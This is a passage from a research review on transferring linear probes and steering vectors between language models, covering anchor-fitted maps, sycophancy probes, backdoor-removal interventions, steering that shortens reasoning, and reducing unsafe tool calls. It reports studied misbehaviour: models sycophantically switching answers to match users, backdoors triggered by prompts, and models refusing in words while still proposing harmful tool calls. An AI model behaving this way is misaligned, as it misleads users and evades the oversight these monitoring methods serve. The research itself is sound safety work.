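| Network alone | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.07 |

Using 33 times as many anchors improved their fit without closing the gap, so overfitting to the original 600 probably doesn't fully explain it. Some of the difference in fit is harmless, since allowing Procrustes one overall scale factor closed about 42% of the gap in R² without changing how any probe ranks texts. The rest of the difference was real, but the better fit still did not help.

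The explanation is that a map can score well on SQuAD sentences while barely predicting three quarters of the directions, because the top quarter held 97.3% of the variance. The concepts were less concentrated in that top quarter, with 19.6% of the native TruthfulQA probe's squared length and 39.6% of the MATH-500 probe's lying outside it.

The ridge penalty shrinks low-variance directions most. Alpman and Altun's ridge map kept 88% of the size of directions in the top quarter by variance and 12% in the bottom quarter. If a concept lies half in each, the map shrinks the low-variance half about seven times more than the other, which tilts the probe away from the concept. Procrustes preserves the relative sizes of all directions, but its predictions are worse on average.

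This result is consistent with the finding about mean-difference probes, since both favour keeping the relative weights of directions unchanged. The covariance adjustment gives too much weight to directions that vary little within the groups, and ridge regression gives almost none to directions that vary little in ordinary prose. Transferring a mean difference with a rotation avoids both problems. Alpman and Altun also tried scaling all directions to equal variance before fitting a rotation, which again enlarges the low-variance ones. With 600 anchors, this raised the anchor cosine from 0.60 to 0.68 but lowered the average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.851.

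Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found the same divergence in a different setting. They aligned small language models, each trained on a single language, using about 5,000 translated sentences per pair of languages. They then checked whether each mapped sentence was closest to its translation. This was true for 88.7% of sentences with a rotation, 81.4% with a ridge-type linear map and 80.9% with a neural network, even though the rotation's squared error was about 50% higher than that of the other two. Zhou and colleagues suggest that finding the right translation depends on angles, which only the rotation preserves.

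Anchor fit is easy to measure without labels, but an engineer who used it to choose between these maps would pick a worse one. The difference in AUROC is modest (about 0.02 for ridge with 20,000 anchors), so a ridge map is still usable.

### Different directions can give similar rankings

The probe cosines above are low even for Procrustes, but the transferred probe with the lowest cosine still detected well. On MATH-500, with 600 anchors, the transferred and native mean differences had a cosine of about 0.13 (an angle of more than 80 degrees), and the transferred probe kept about 95% of the native probe's margin above chance.

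Suppose, for example, that the hidden states of all the test texts have almost the same second coordinate. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 7) then rank the texts in the same order, although their cosine similarity is only 0.14. The second probe puts most of its weight on a coordinate that barely varies, so that weight has almost no effect on the ranking. If later texts vary along the second coordinate, the probes will rank them very differently.

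A transferred probe may therefore still work even if the cosine is low. High retention does not prove that the two models represent the concept in the same way, or that the probe will keep agreeing with the native one on unfamiliar material. This matters most when the labelled tests cover only material that people can judge.

Sampling noise explains only part of the disagreement. Two mean differences computed from separate halves of the MATH-500 training data in one model had a cosine of 0.78. Alpman and Altun corrected for this noise and for the fact that 600 anchors can cover at most 599 directions. After these corrections, an agreement of 1 would mean that no other mismatch remains. Agreement was 0.63 on hh-rlhf, 0.51 on XSTest, 0.37 on TruthfulQA and 0.21 on MATH-500.

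Probes can also stay accurate when a developer trains a new model from an old one, even if the direction separating the two classes rotates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harmful-request probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models trained from its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The probes needed no alignment map because the new models started from the base model's weights and largely kept its coordinates. The difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027.

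The probes on the reasoning models kept 88–98% of the distance between the groups, more than the 82–86% they would have kept if the loss depended only on how far the direction had rotated. Tsatsos's explanation is that the direction turned partly towards directions along which the prompts barely vary, like the second coordinate in the example.

The probes' flaws also transferred. On a separate dataset, OR-Bench, the probes flagged 29–42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Stable transfer shows that a probe still detects what it detected before, which in this case was partly the appearance of harm.

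Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, develop the idea into a theory of what an alignment has to preserve. They treat two hidden states as equivalent if every linear probe in a given set gives them the same score. Merging equivalent states leaves one dimension per independent probe. With 20 independent probes in models of width 4,096, two models need to agree on 20 dimensions and can differ in the other 4,076. Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes in two models can produce the same family of scores on the same texts, exactly one linear map matches the dimensions left after merging so that every score agrees.

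This approach was used to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without target labels. It also shows when the shared probes do not cover a monitor, which leaves no basis for transferring it. But the theorem assumes that both models can produce the same scores, and a transfer experiment still has to establish whether a strong model and a weak one share a concept in this sense.

### Labels about a model's own behaviour

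In the four main tasks, whether a prompt is harmful or a statement is false depends only on the text, so the correct label is the same for every model. Other labels describe what a model does with the text, and these may differ between models.

Alpman and Altun tested this with sycophancy, using the four Qwen and Gemma models and 300 test prompts. Each prompt contained a two-option question and the user's opinion. They labeled an example positive if the model switched its answer to match the user's. Native mean-difference probes predicted the switch with an AUROC of 0.78, and transferred ones with 0.71. For logistic probes, the AUROC fell further, from 0.82 to 0.62.

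To find the cause, they tested the source probe in three stages. They first applied it to the source model's states and compared its scores with the source model's behaviour. They then compared the same scores with the target model's behaviour. Any loss here comes from the models behaving differently, because the probe has not yet been transferred. Finally, they applied the transferred probe to the target's states. Any further loss comes from the translation.

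| Mean-difference probe | All 300 prompts | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source states, source behaviour | 0.781 | 0.913 |
| Source states, target behaviour | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| Target states, target behaviour | 0.707 | 0.798 |

On the shared prompts, where the user's opinion went against both models, 98% of the average loss came from the models behaving differently and almost none from translation. The two models made the same decision on 69.8% of these prompts, compared with about 59% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a probe that gave the same verdict on the target model as on the source for every prompt would therefore be wrong about the target on many of them.

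Over all 300 prompts, translation caused 69% of the average loss, so different behaviour does not fully explain the loss. With logistic probes, translation caused about half the loss even on the shared prompts. The test used only 32 distinct claims, and the uncertainty on each share of the loss is large.

Bakker and Louizos's probes for the option a model was about to choose transferred almost perfectly, but the state they read necessarily encodes that choice. A sycophancy probe may instead detect features of a prompt that made the source model give in. Similarly, a probe meant to detect lying could work in the stronger model if it detects some internal sign that accompanies lying in both models, but if it detects the kinds of question on which the weak model lies, it will miss lies that the stronger model tells for other reasons.

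### From smaller models to larger ones

Alpman and Altun's models are too close in size to show what happens across a large gap in capability. Size had no consistent effect within their range. Transfer from other families on TruthfulQA kept about 84% of the native margin in the larger Gemma model and 91% in the smaller one, but 94% in the larger Qwen model and 78% in the smaller one.

Bakker and Louizos tested transfer across a much larger gap, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. They trained a probe on the small model to predict correct answers to MMLU exam questions. It scored 0.682 on the small model and 0.948 on the large one, where a probe trained on the large model scored 0.960. A probe can do better in the stronger model because that model separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

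This is the most encouraging result so far for transferring a probe from a weak model to a strong one, but like the other trivia probes, this one may partly detect the model's choice instead of the truth. Bakker and Louizos also had correct labels for all the training questions, whether or not the small model could answer them, so the experiment does not show that a probe trained only on easy questions would work on hard ones.

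### Varied anchors and several sources

Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with an equal mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages other than English. The average score on the four main tasks hardly changed, from 0.878 to 0.880, but on the deepset prompt injections, mean-difference probes rose from 0.781 to 0.887 and logistic probes from 0.835 to 0.944. The 600 mixed texts did better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences. Most of the gain came from the dialogue and the other languages, but dialogue alone lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.028.

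Unlabelled texts from the task itself raised the four-task average further, to 0.902, and the TruthfulQA score from 0.806 to 0.857. The TruthfulQA anchors used the same question-and-answer format as the test, which accounts for some of that gain. Researchers who oversee a strong model could use this approach even on material they cannot judge.

Using several source models also reduced the loss. Alpman and Altun mapped the mean differences from models in other families to each target, scaled each to length one, and averaged them. This closed 38–46% of the remaining gap to the native probe on XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500. On TruthfulQA, the typical AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.821, compared with 0.865 for the native probe. Combining this method with 20,000 anchors raised the AUROC to 0.838.

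Averaging works when the errors differ between sources. Suppose each transferred direction is the correct one plus an error of equal length, and the errors are perpendicular to the correct direction and to each other. Then a single transferred direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the correct one, and the average of three has a cosine of 0.87. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the sources share. If several weak models represent a popular misconception as true, their average will too.

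An engineer who replaces models repeatedly might also transfer a probe from each model to the next. Alpman and Altun transferred probes through an intermediate model, using different anchors for each step. The typical chain kept 96–99.9% of the performance of direct transfer, but the worst kept 47%.

### How many labels a transfer is worth

An alternative to transferring a probe is to train a native probe on a few labelled examples. Alpman and Altun trained native probes with 4 to 64 labels and estimated how many labels they needed to match a transfer from one source: at most 4 for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. These estimates are rough because the curves are noisy and nearly flat in places, and a second estimate gave about 13 for TruthfulQA and 28 for hh-rlhf. Matching the average of several sources took an estimated 6 labels for XSTest, 27 for TruthfulQA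 and more than 64 for the other two tasks.

On TruthfulQA, native probes scored 0.693 with 4 labels, 0.774 with 8, 0.817 with 16 and 0.881 with 64. If experts can reliably judge a few dozen of a strong model's hard examples, training a native probe on those judgements may work as well as transfer, and it would avoid the risk that the weak model's distinction fails on hard material. Transfer has a clearer advantage when experts can label almost nothing, but with so few labels nobody can check whether the transferred probe is accurate.

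A few labels added little to a transferred probe. Alpman and Altun trained logistic probes on up to 16 labeled target examples, with a penalty for deviating from the averaged transferred direction. These probes beat both the transferred probe and a probe trained only on the target labels by their chosen margin of 0.01 on just one task, TruthfulQA. There, the combined method scored 0.834 with 16 labels, compared with 0.822 for transfer alone and 0.817 for the labels alone.

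## Transferring steering vectors

A transferred steering vector has to change what the target model writes, whereas a transferred probe only has to rank texts correctly. Researchers translate the vector with the forward map, choose how strongly to add it, and compare the steered model with the unsteered one. In most published tests, researchers report success for at least some behaviours. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on which texts they used to fit the map. Several studies also found that transferred vectors can weaken a model's safeguards.

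### Maps fitted on the concept's own examples

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) tested steering vectors for eleven concepts in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, transferring vectors from each model to the other two. For seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, survival instinct and willingness to be corrected, the steering vector was the mean difference between answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not. For the other four concepts, including happiness and fear, it was the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most (their first principal component).

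In their main experiment, they fitted the map by unpenalised least squares on the same labelled pairs that had produced the steering vector. They then tested the steered models on 50 two-choice questions per behaviour. Averaged over all seven behaviours, transferred vectors raised the probability of the matching answer by 11.6 percentage points, and native vectors by 11.7. When they copied the vector without a map or used a random matrix as the map, most probabilities ended up near 50%.

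The way the map was fitted nearly guaranteed that the transfer would look almost perfect. Suppose there are only two texts. The positive one has the source state (1, 0) and the target state (5, 2), and the negative one has the source state (0, 1) and the target state (−1, 7). The least-squares map, with rows (5, −1) and (2, 7), reproduces both target states exactly. It sends the source's mean difference, (1, −1), to (6, −5). The target's own mean difference is (5, 2) − (−1, 7), which is also (6, −5). The two would agree whatever the target states were.

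The general argument needs only one property of least squares. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the source and target states of text i, and let aᵢ be 1/n₁ for each of the n₁ positive texts and −1/n₀ for each of the n₀ negative ones. The two models' mean differences are then

Δ_A = Σ aᵢxᵢ and Δ_B = Σ aᵢyᵢ

The map M leaves an error rᵢ = yᵢ − Mxᵢ on each text. These errors satisfy

Σ rᵢxᵢᵀ = 0

because otherwise a small change to M would reduce the total squared error. Multiplying by any vector w gives Σ rᵢ(wᵀxᵢ) = 0. Now suppose that a linear probe w on the source model reproduces the labels, so that wᵀxᵢ = aᵢ for every text. Then Σ aᵢrᵢ = 0, and therefore

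Δ_B − MΔ_A = Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − Mxᵢ) = 0

The map takes the source model's mean-difference vector to the target model's when the probe fits every label exactly. If the probe has a small error eᵢ on each label, the mapped vector differs from the target's by Σ eᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the map's error on example i. This difference is small if the source states predict either the labels or the target states well.

With few enough texts, such a probe always exists. A probe on a state with 4,096 entries has 4,096 weights, so it can match any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,096 texts whose states are linearly independent. The datasets of Huang and colleagues contain between 128 and 1,000 examples, or at most 2,000 texts even if each example is a pair. The states have 3,584 entries in Qwen2 7B and 4,096 in the two Llama models, so the least-squares map can reproduce every target state in the fit. It also maps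 any weighted sum of source states, such as the vectors for happiness and fear, to the same weighted sum of target states.

The individual results are consistent with this argument. For survival instinct in Llama 2, the probability of the matching answer was 60.00% with the native vector, 59.95% with the vector from Qwen2, and 59.97% with the one from Llama 3.1. The controls with a random matrix and with no map show only that an arbitrary vector does not work. They do not address the problem that the target model's own states for the labelled texts determine the vector the fitted map produces. Anyone who has run those texts through the target model could average the states in each of the two groups and would not need the map.

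### Maps fitted on another concept

Huang and colleagues also fitted each map on examples of a different concept, which removes the guarantee. They count 4 failures in 216 cases with same-concept maps and 17 in 216 with different-concept maps. But their tables list 108 results for each condition, and by direct count, 10 results with same-concept maps and 22 with different-concept maps fall below the unsteered model. The native vector also failed in all 10 of the same-concept cases, but it worked in 15 of the 22 different-concept cases.

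Averages over the published results show where the losses occur. Each number is the gain in score over the unsteered model, and GPT-4o mini assigned the scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Native vector | Map from the same concept | Map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven behaviours, probability of matching answer | +11.7 points | +11.6 points | +10.0 points |
| Seven behaviours, score of free responses | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.31 |
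| Happiness, score of free responses | +3.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| Fear, score of free responses | +3.0 | +3.8 | +0.4 |

On questions with fixed answers, the transferred vectors kept about 86% of the native gain, which is evidence of transfer. The test is fairly easy, though, because the seven datasets share one format, and a map fitted on one has been trained on many texts that end like those in another. In free writing, the vectors for the same behaviours kept about half of the gain, and the vectors for fear kept much less.

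Results also varied between models. The happiness vector from Llama 2 raised Qwen2's score from 3.82 to 7.32 with a map from the same concept, but only to 3.88 with a map from another concept. With the map from another concept, the vector from Llama 3.1 still raised the score to 7.42. Weaker steering probably accounts for some of the drop for Llama 2, because Huang and colleagues set the strength for the emotions by hand, at 4.0 in the first test and 1.8 in the second. For fear in Qwen2, they lowered it from 6.0 to 0.5. These settings are not strictly comparable, because the mapped vectors may differ in length.

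They also argue that maps fitted on different concepts are nearly the same matrix. Measured by the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, two such maps were 28 to 574 apart on average, compared with about 3,800 to 4,100 for a random matrix. But a random matrix with 4,096 × 3,584 entries of variance one already has a size of √(4,096 × 3,584) ≈ 3,831, so the comparison mostly measures how large the random matrix is. The vectors' success on the multiple-choice questions is better evidence that the maps have something in common.

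They again fitted the maps on the concept's own examples when they transferred vectors from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to larger models, including Qwen2 7B. The small model's states have 896 entries, and four of the seven behaviours have more examples than that, so the map cannot always fit every text exactly. The transferred vector will still nearly match the larger model's own vector if a linear probe on the small model separates the examples well. The experiment therefore shows that the small model can distinguish the examples, but not that a vector found there would work in the larger model if the map were fitted on unrelated text.

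Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred interventions that remove backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map. According to Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and trained their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. The proof above does not cover nonlinear maps, but the concern is similar. A flexible network that has learned the target's states for prompts with and without the trigger may reproduce the target's own difference between them. Removing a backdoor with a map trained on other data would be a stronger test of transfer.

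### Maps fitted on general text

Bello and colleagues avoided the circularity by fitting their maps on text unrelated to the steering vectors. They propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map can approximately translate the states of some layer in one into those of some layer in the other. They think this is because such models learn the same universal set of features and each keeps a lower-dimensional projection of it.

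One of their arguments for this comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They compared two dictionaries of 16,384 directions each, where a direction has 2,304 entries for Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 for Gemma-2 9B. They predicted the smaller model's directions from the larger model's by least squares, with an error of about 114, far lower than for random matrices.

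That error is close to what chance would produce. If every direction has length one, as is usual in such dictionaries, the smaller dictionary has a total size of √16,384 = 128, and the fit explains 1 − (114/128)² ≈ 21% of its squared size. With 16,384 rows, 3,584 meaningless predictors would explain about 3,584/16,384 ≈ 22%. Separately trained dictionaries also list their features in different orders, so there is no reason to expect feature 500 in one to correspond to feature 500 in the other. The comparison gives little support to the idea of universal features but does not rule it out.

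Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with steering experiments. They trained an affine map from the 2B model to the 9B model on 10 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. They used layer 20 in both models, although this is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and only halfway through the 9B model. They computed mean differences for 13 multiple-choice tasks on traits such as openness, narcissism and corrigibility. For each question, they recorded the 9B model's raw score for the answer that shows the trait minus its raw score for the other answer, and compared these values under native and transferred steering.

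At each steering strength, they correlated the two sets of values across questions. The average correlation per task ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, but the correlation can be high even if the transferred vector has no effect. For example, the unsteered model's values for four questions might be −4, −1, 2 and 5. If the native vector raises each by 2, giving −2, 1, 4 and 7, and the transferred vector changes nothing, the correlation is still 1 because the values already differed across questions before steering.

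The average squared difference between the two sets would reveal such a failure if the native effect were large. This average ranged from 0.005 to 0.096 across the tasks. A value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.2 per question. That is close agreement if native steering moved the values by 2, but could be complete failure if it moved them by only 0.2.

Bello and colleagues' formula for the transferred vector also includes the map's offset, which should cancel for a steering vector. Keeping the offset adds the same component to every transferred vector, whatever the concept.

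Free writing gives clearer evidence that the transfer has an effect. Bello and colleagues used directions from the 2B model to steer the 9B model toward mentioning dogs, writing in capital letters and writing in French. A map from the 2B model's sparse autoencoder features worked better than one from its hidden states. They attribute this to information lost when the features are recovered from a hidden state. The map from features also has about seven times as many inputs, which may account for some of its better fit.

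### A map fitted on vocabulary

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber et al., 2025) fitted a map between two models without running any text through them. A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the dot product of a token's output vector with the final hidden state, the more likely the model is to predict that token next. Models of one family usually share a vocabulary, so each token has one output vector in each model. Lee and colleagues sampled 100,000 tokens, fitted a least-squares map between the two models' output vectors for those tokens, and applied it to steering vectors from middle layers.

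Transferring a steering vector can work because a vector added halfway through the model is still part of the final hidden state, where it raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point the same way. Lee and colleagues checked which tokens lie closest to a vector for preferring short-term rewards. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the model's own vector was close to "straightforward" and "simple", while a vector mapped from the 8-billion-parameter model was close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

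Lee and colleagues transferred vectors for the seven behaviours that Huang and colleagues also used, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model. In most cases, the probability of the behaviour changed with steering strength much as it did under the native vector. They also transferred vectors between four sizes of GPT-2 to reduce toxic text on 1,199 prompts, and the effects were again mostly similar to those of native steering. The map uses no examples of the concept, so this agreement is not circular. However, the results are shown as curves and bars without a summary of effect sizes, which makes it hard to judge how much of the native effect the transferred vectors reproduce.

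The method also assumes that directions in the middle layers keep their meaning up to the output, and it needs the two vocabularies to be arranged similarly. The similarities between output vectors agreed closely across models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but much less across Gemma-2 models. Lee and colleagues did not try to steer Gemma-2, so it is unclear whether lower agreement would make the transfer fail.

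### Changing the language of a reply

Chen and colleagues steered Gemma-2 models to answer English prompts in another language, which is easy to check with an automatic language detector. For each of 20 languages, they computed a mean difference from English using translated proceedings of the European Parliament, then transferred it from the 2B model to the 9B model with the upward map described earlier. They tested the transferred vectors on 163 prompts that did not ask for a particular language.

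Their method sets how far the state lies along the steering vector v, instead of adding a fixed amount:

h′ = h + (z̄ − h · v)v

Here v has length one, and z̄ is the average of h · v over tokens in the desired language. Chen and colleagues recomputed z̄ in the 9B model after mapping v. The direction comes from the small model, but setting its strength requires running texts in the desired language through the large model.

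The table shows the share of replies in the desired language. It includes all six languages where the 9B model's native vector worked at least half the time, and two where it worked less often.

| Language | 2B model, native vector | 9B model, native vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
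| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |

Across the first six languages, native vectors succeeded 75% of the time and transferred ones 34%. The Greek result is the most informative because each model's native vector made it answer in Greek more than 80% of the time, but the transferred vector almost never worked. Both models therefore have a direction that makes them answer in Greek, and the map must be losing it.

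Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the mostly English corpus they used to fit the map. A map fitted on a corpus with almost no Greek can predict the target model's states well on average without learning how Greek affects them. Adding Greek text to the anchors might fix this, and it requires no paired Greek and English sentences. A more varied set of anchors helped Alpman and Altun's prompt-injection probes, but Chen and colleagues did not test this for steering.

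For French and Italian, the native vectors in the 9B model mostly failed, while the vectors transferred from the 2B model succeeded more than half of the time. The 9B model can clearly be steered into French, so there was probably something wrong with the native vector or its strength. A native vector is therefore not always a good upper limit for a transferred one. Over all 20 languages, native vectors averaged 32% success and transferred ones 22%, but this small gap is misleading because the native average includes many failures.

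Transfer in the other direction was somewhat more even. The 9B model's Greek vector made the 2B model reply in Greek 48% of the time, compared with 85% for the 2B model's own vector. Transfer still failed for many less common languages, including Latvian, where the rate fell from 50% to 0%.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues transferred vectors for following format instructions between the chat versions of the two models. Some transferred vectors matched the native ones, but results from the small model to the large one were generally weak. They suspect the cause is the special markers that separate turns in a chat, because they computed the vectors at the end of a prompt, where these markers appear, but fitted the map on text without them. As with Greek, the map had to translate states unlike those they had fitted it on.

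### Shorter reasoning in much larger models

*VERS* transfers a steering vector across the largest gap in size so far, from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 235 billion. The vector makes a Qwen3 model check its own work less often while it reasons about a math problem. To build the vector, the method uses a trained network to describe in words the model's hidden state just before a check begins. It then rewrites the description to predict a further step of the solution instead, and a second network converts both versions back into hidden states. The steering vector is the difference between these two states, averaged over 35 places in one solution. Steering a larger model requires only this vector, not the two networks, which transfer less well.

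The maps came from ridge regression on about 46,700 token positions in web documents and reasoning texts. They connect layers about 70% of the way through each model. At paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens of reasoning, the method changes the hidden state h to

h + α‖h‖N

where N is the mapped direction at length one. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the state itself. The strength was 0.75 for the models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and 1.5 for the one with 235 billion, chosen for each model on separate development questions.

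The main test used 400 questions from the MATH dataset, and a harder test used 128 competition problems. Token savings in the table are for the MATH questions, except for the largest model's random direction, which was tested on development questions. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved, transferred vector | Tokens saved, mapped random vector | Accuracy change, MATH | Accuracy change, competition |
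|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | – | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −6.6% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −7.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −3.5% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The transferred vector saved about as many tokens in the larger models as in the source model. Mapped random vectors made solutions longer, so neither the map nor the disturbance from adding a large vector explains the savings. The maps were also not fitted on pairs of doubting and non-doubting examples, so the result does not have the circularity of Huang and colleagues' first experiment.

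A second comparison shows how much of a vector's effect is lost in transfer. A vector computed in the 8B model as the mean difference between states before a normal paragraph and states before a check saved 26.7% of tokens in that model. The same kind of vector, computed in the 1.7B model and mapped to the 8B model, saved 22.0%, about 82% as much. The vector from edited descriptions did better than both, but those differences also reflect a different method of finding the direction.

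The larger models answered 98–99% of these MATH questions correctly without steering, so their small accuracy losses are little evidence of whether they still reason as well. On the competition problems, accuracy fell at every size. It also fell in the source model, so the transfer is not the main cause. The direction seems to suppress useful checks along with useless ones. On another set of MATH questions, the source model lost no accuracy at the easiest level and 8.2 points at the hardest. The vector's side effect therefore transferred to the larger models too, and easy questions would not have revealed it there.

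All four models belong to one family and share a tokenizer. It is also unclear how much steering adds beyond a simple instruction in the larger models. In the 1.7B model, a prompt asking for concise solutions reduced token use by 24% on that second set of MATH questions, while the vector reduced it by 31% but lowered accuracy more.

### Reducing unsafe tool calls

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida et al., 2026) studies language models that can call tools, for example to query records or process job applications. Some models refuse a harmful request in words but still propose the tool call that would carry it out. *PRISM* looks in a smaller model for a direction that reduces such calls, then maps it into a larger model of the same family.

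They ran 35 harmful scenarios in five languages through the smaller model, sampled four responses to each, and recorded the fraction z that contained an unsafe call. Within each language, they computed

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)hᵢ

where hᵢ is the hidden state just before the response to input i, z̄ is the average fraction and N is the number of inputs. They then added the results for the five languages. If every fraction were 0 or 1, the sum for one language would be a multiple of the mean difference between unsafe and safe cases. The fractions also allow an input with two unsafe responses out of four to count less than one with four. Subtracting the direction from the hidden states should make unsafe calls rarer.

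The map between the two models is a ridge regression fitted on their states for 1,024 inputs, all harmless. Each model's states were first reduced to 256 principal components. This makes the fit manageable with so few inputs, but it also discards any part of the steering vector outside those components. The components retained 59% of the vector's squared length in the Ministral model and 42% in the Llama model.

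On 40 new scenarios, vectors transferred from 8B models still lowered the share of responses with unsafe calls, from 18.6% to 10.9% in Ministral 14B and from 48.4% to 13.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy on a benchmark of legitimate tool use fell by 0.8 points for Ministral and did not change for Llama. Random directions of the same strength changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.6 points. Bonás and colleagues did not test for a reduction in the Qwen models because these proposed too few unsafe calls without steering to provide a basis for choosing a strength.

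Llama had the larger reduction in unsafe calls, although its map was less accurate. On held-out harmless inputs, the Llama map left 60% of the variation in the target's states unexplained, compared with 25% for the Ministral map. This agrees with the earlier finding that a map can translate a particular direction usefully even if it predicts whole states poorly. But Llama also had more unsafe calls to remove and received stronger steering, so the two cases do not show that a less accurate map works just as well.

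It is less certain that the vector works because it represents unsafe behaviour. In another test on the 70B model, directions built from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the transferred one. Shuffling the labels still produces a weighted sum of states from harmful requests, which may point in some general direction that affects tool use. Bonás and colleagues also found that transferred directions had no consistent advantage over ones estimated in the larger model.

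They chose the strength by observing the larger model's behaviour on separate scenarios, much as the strengths in *VERS* depended on the larger models' answers to development questions. This requires someone who can judge the larger model's behaviour. Here, other language models judged the final results, and they often disagreed. Two of them gave different verdicts on 59% of 952 responses from the 70B model that contained possible unsafe calls. Depending on the judge, the same steering vector reduced unsafe calls by 12 to 39 percentage points.

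## Why detecting a concept transfers better than changing it

Most studies transfer either probes or steering vectors. Chen and colleagues transferred both, but they tested them on different pairs of models, so their results cannot show which transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two directly by transferring the same concepts as both probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The steering vectors usually lost more in transfer than the probes. This is partly because, even within a single model, the direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that changes behaviour most.

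### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker used the adjustable family of probes from the section on transferring probes, which runs from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per coordinate. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 and a mean difference of (5, 1), the first entry of w is 0.05 times the second at λ = 0, 1.7 times at λ = τ, and 4.2 times at λ = 10τ. In the mean difference, the first entry is 5 times the second.

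A steering vector can look strong simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured each vector's side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_w)

Here p₀ and p_w are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers steered at six strengths and estimated each vector's effect at the same small value of K.

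Suppose two vectors of equal strength both improve the behaviour by 0.6, but one has four times the side effect, K, of the other. At small strengths, K grows with the square of the strength, while the improvement grows roughly in proportion to it. Halving the strength of the more disruptive vector therefore makes the side effects equal, but reduces its improvement to about 0.3.

The steering effect for truthfulness is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and for sentiment it is the change in the log-odds of positive words relative to negative ones. Even when side effects on neutral sentences are equal, disruption on the questions may differ.

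### The split inside one model

Probes worked best near λ = τ in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while mean differences scored 0.60–0.89. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. The table gives each direction's steering effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect in the same model.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
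| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 74% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 80% | 112% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 107% | 103% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 121% | 129% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 142% | 151% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 127% | 116% |

The best truthfulness probes therefore steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference. The best sentiment probes steered about as strongly as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions steered more strongly than both. However, the sentiment probes used up to 120 words of a review, while steering acted on its first 24 words and an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, the sentiment direction at τ steered only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of intermediate directions also disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

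The best setting for steering depends on the texts, but in a sweep over ten layers per model, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The difference is large in Gemma, where the mean differences barely detect truthfulness (0.60) or sentiment (0.63) but still steer both.

Researchers had already compared trained probes with mean differences, which are the directions between the group averages. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) presented them as the two natural choices for steering toward truthful answers. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) then found that mean differences were about as accurate as trained probes but influenced the model's outputs more. In *AxBench* (2025), a test of 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, the two methods detected concepts about equally well,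 with AUROCs of 0.942 for mean differences and 0.940 for probes. For steering, mean differences scored 0.239 out of 2 and probes scored 0.098.

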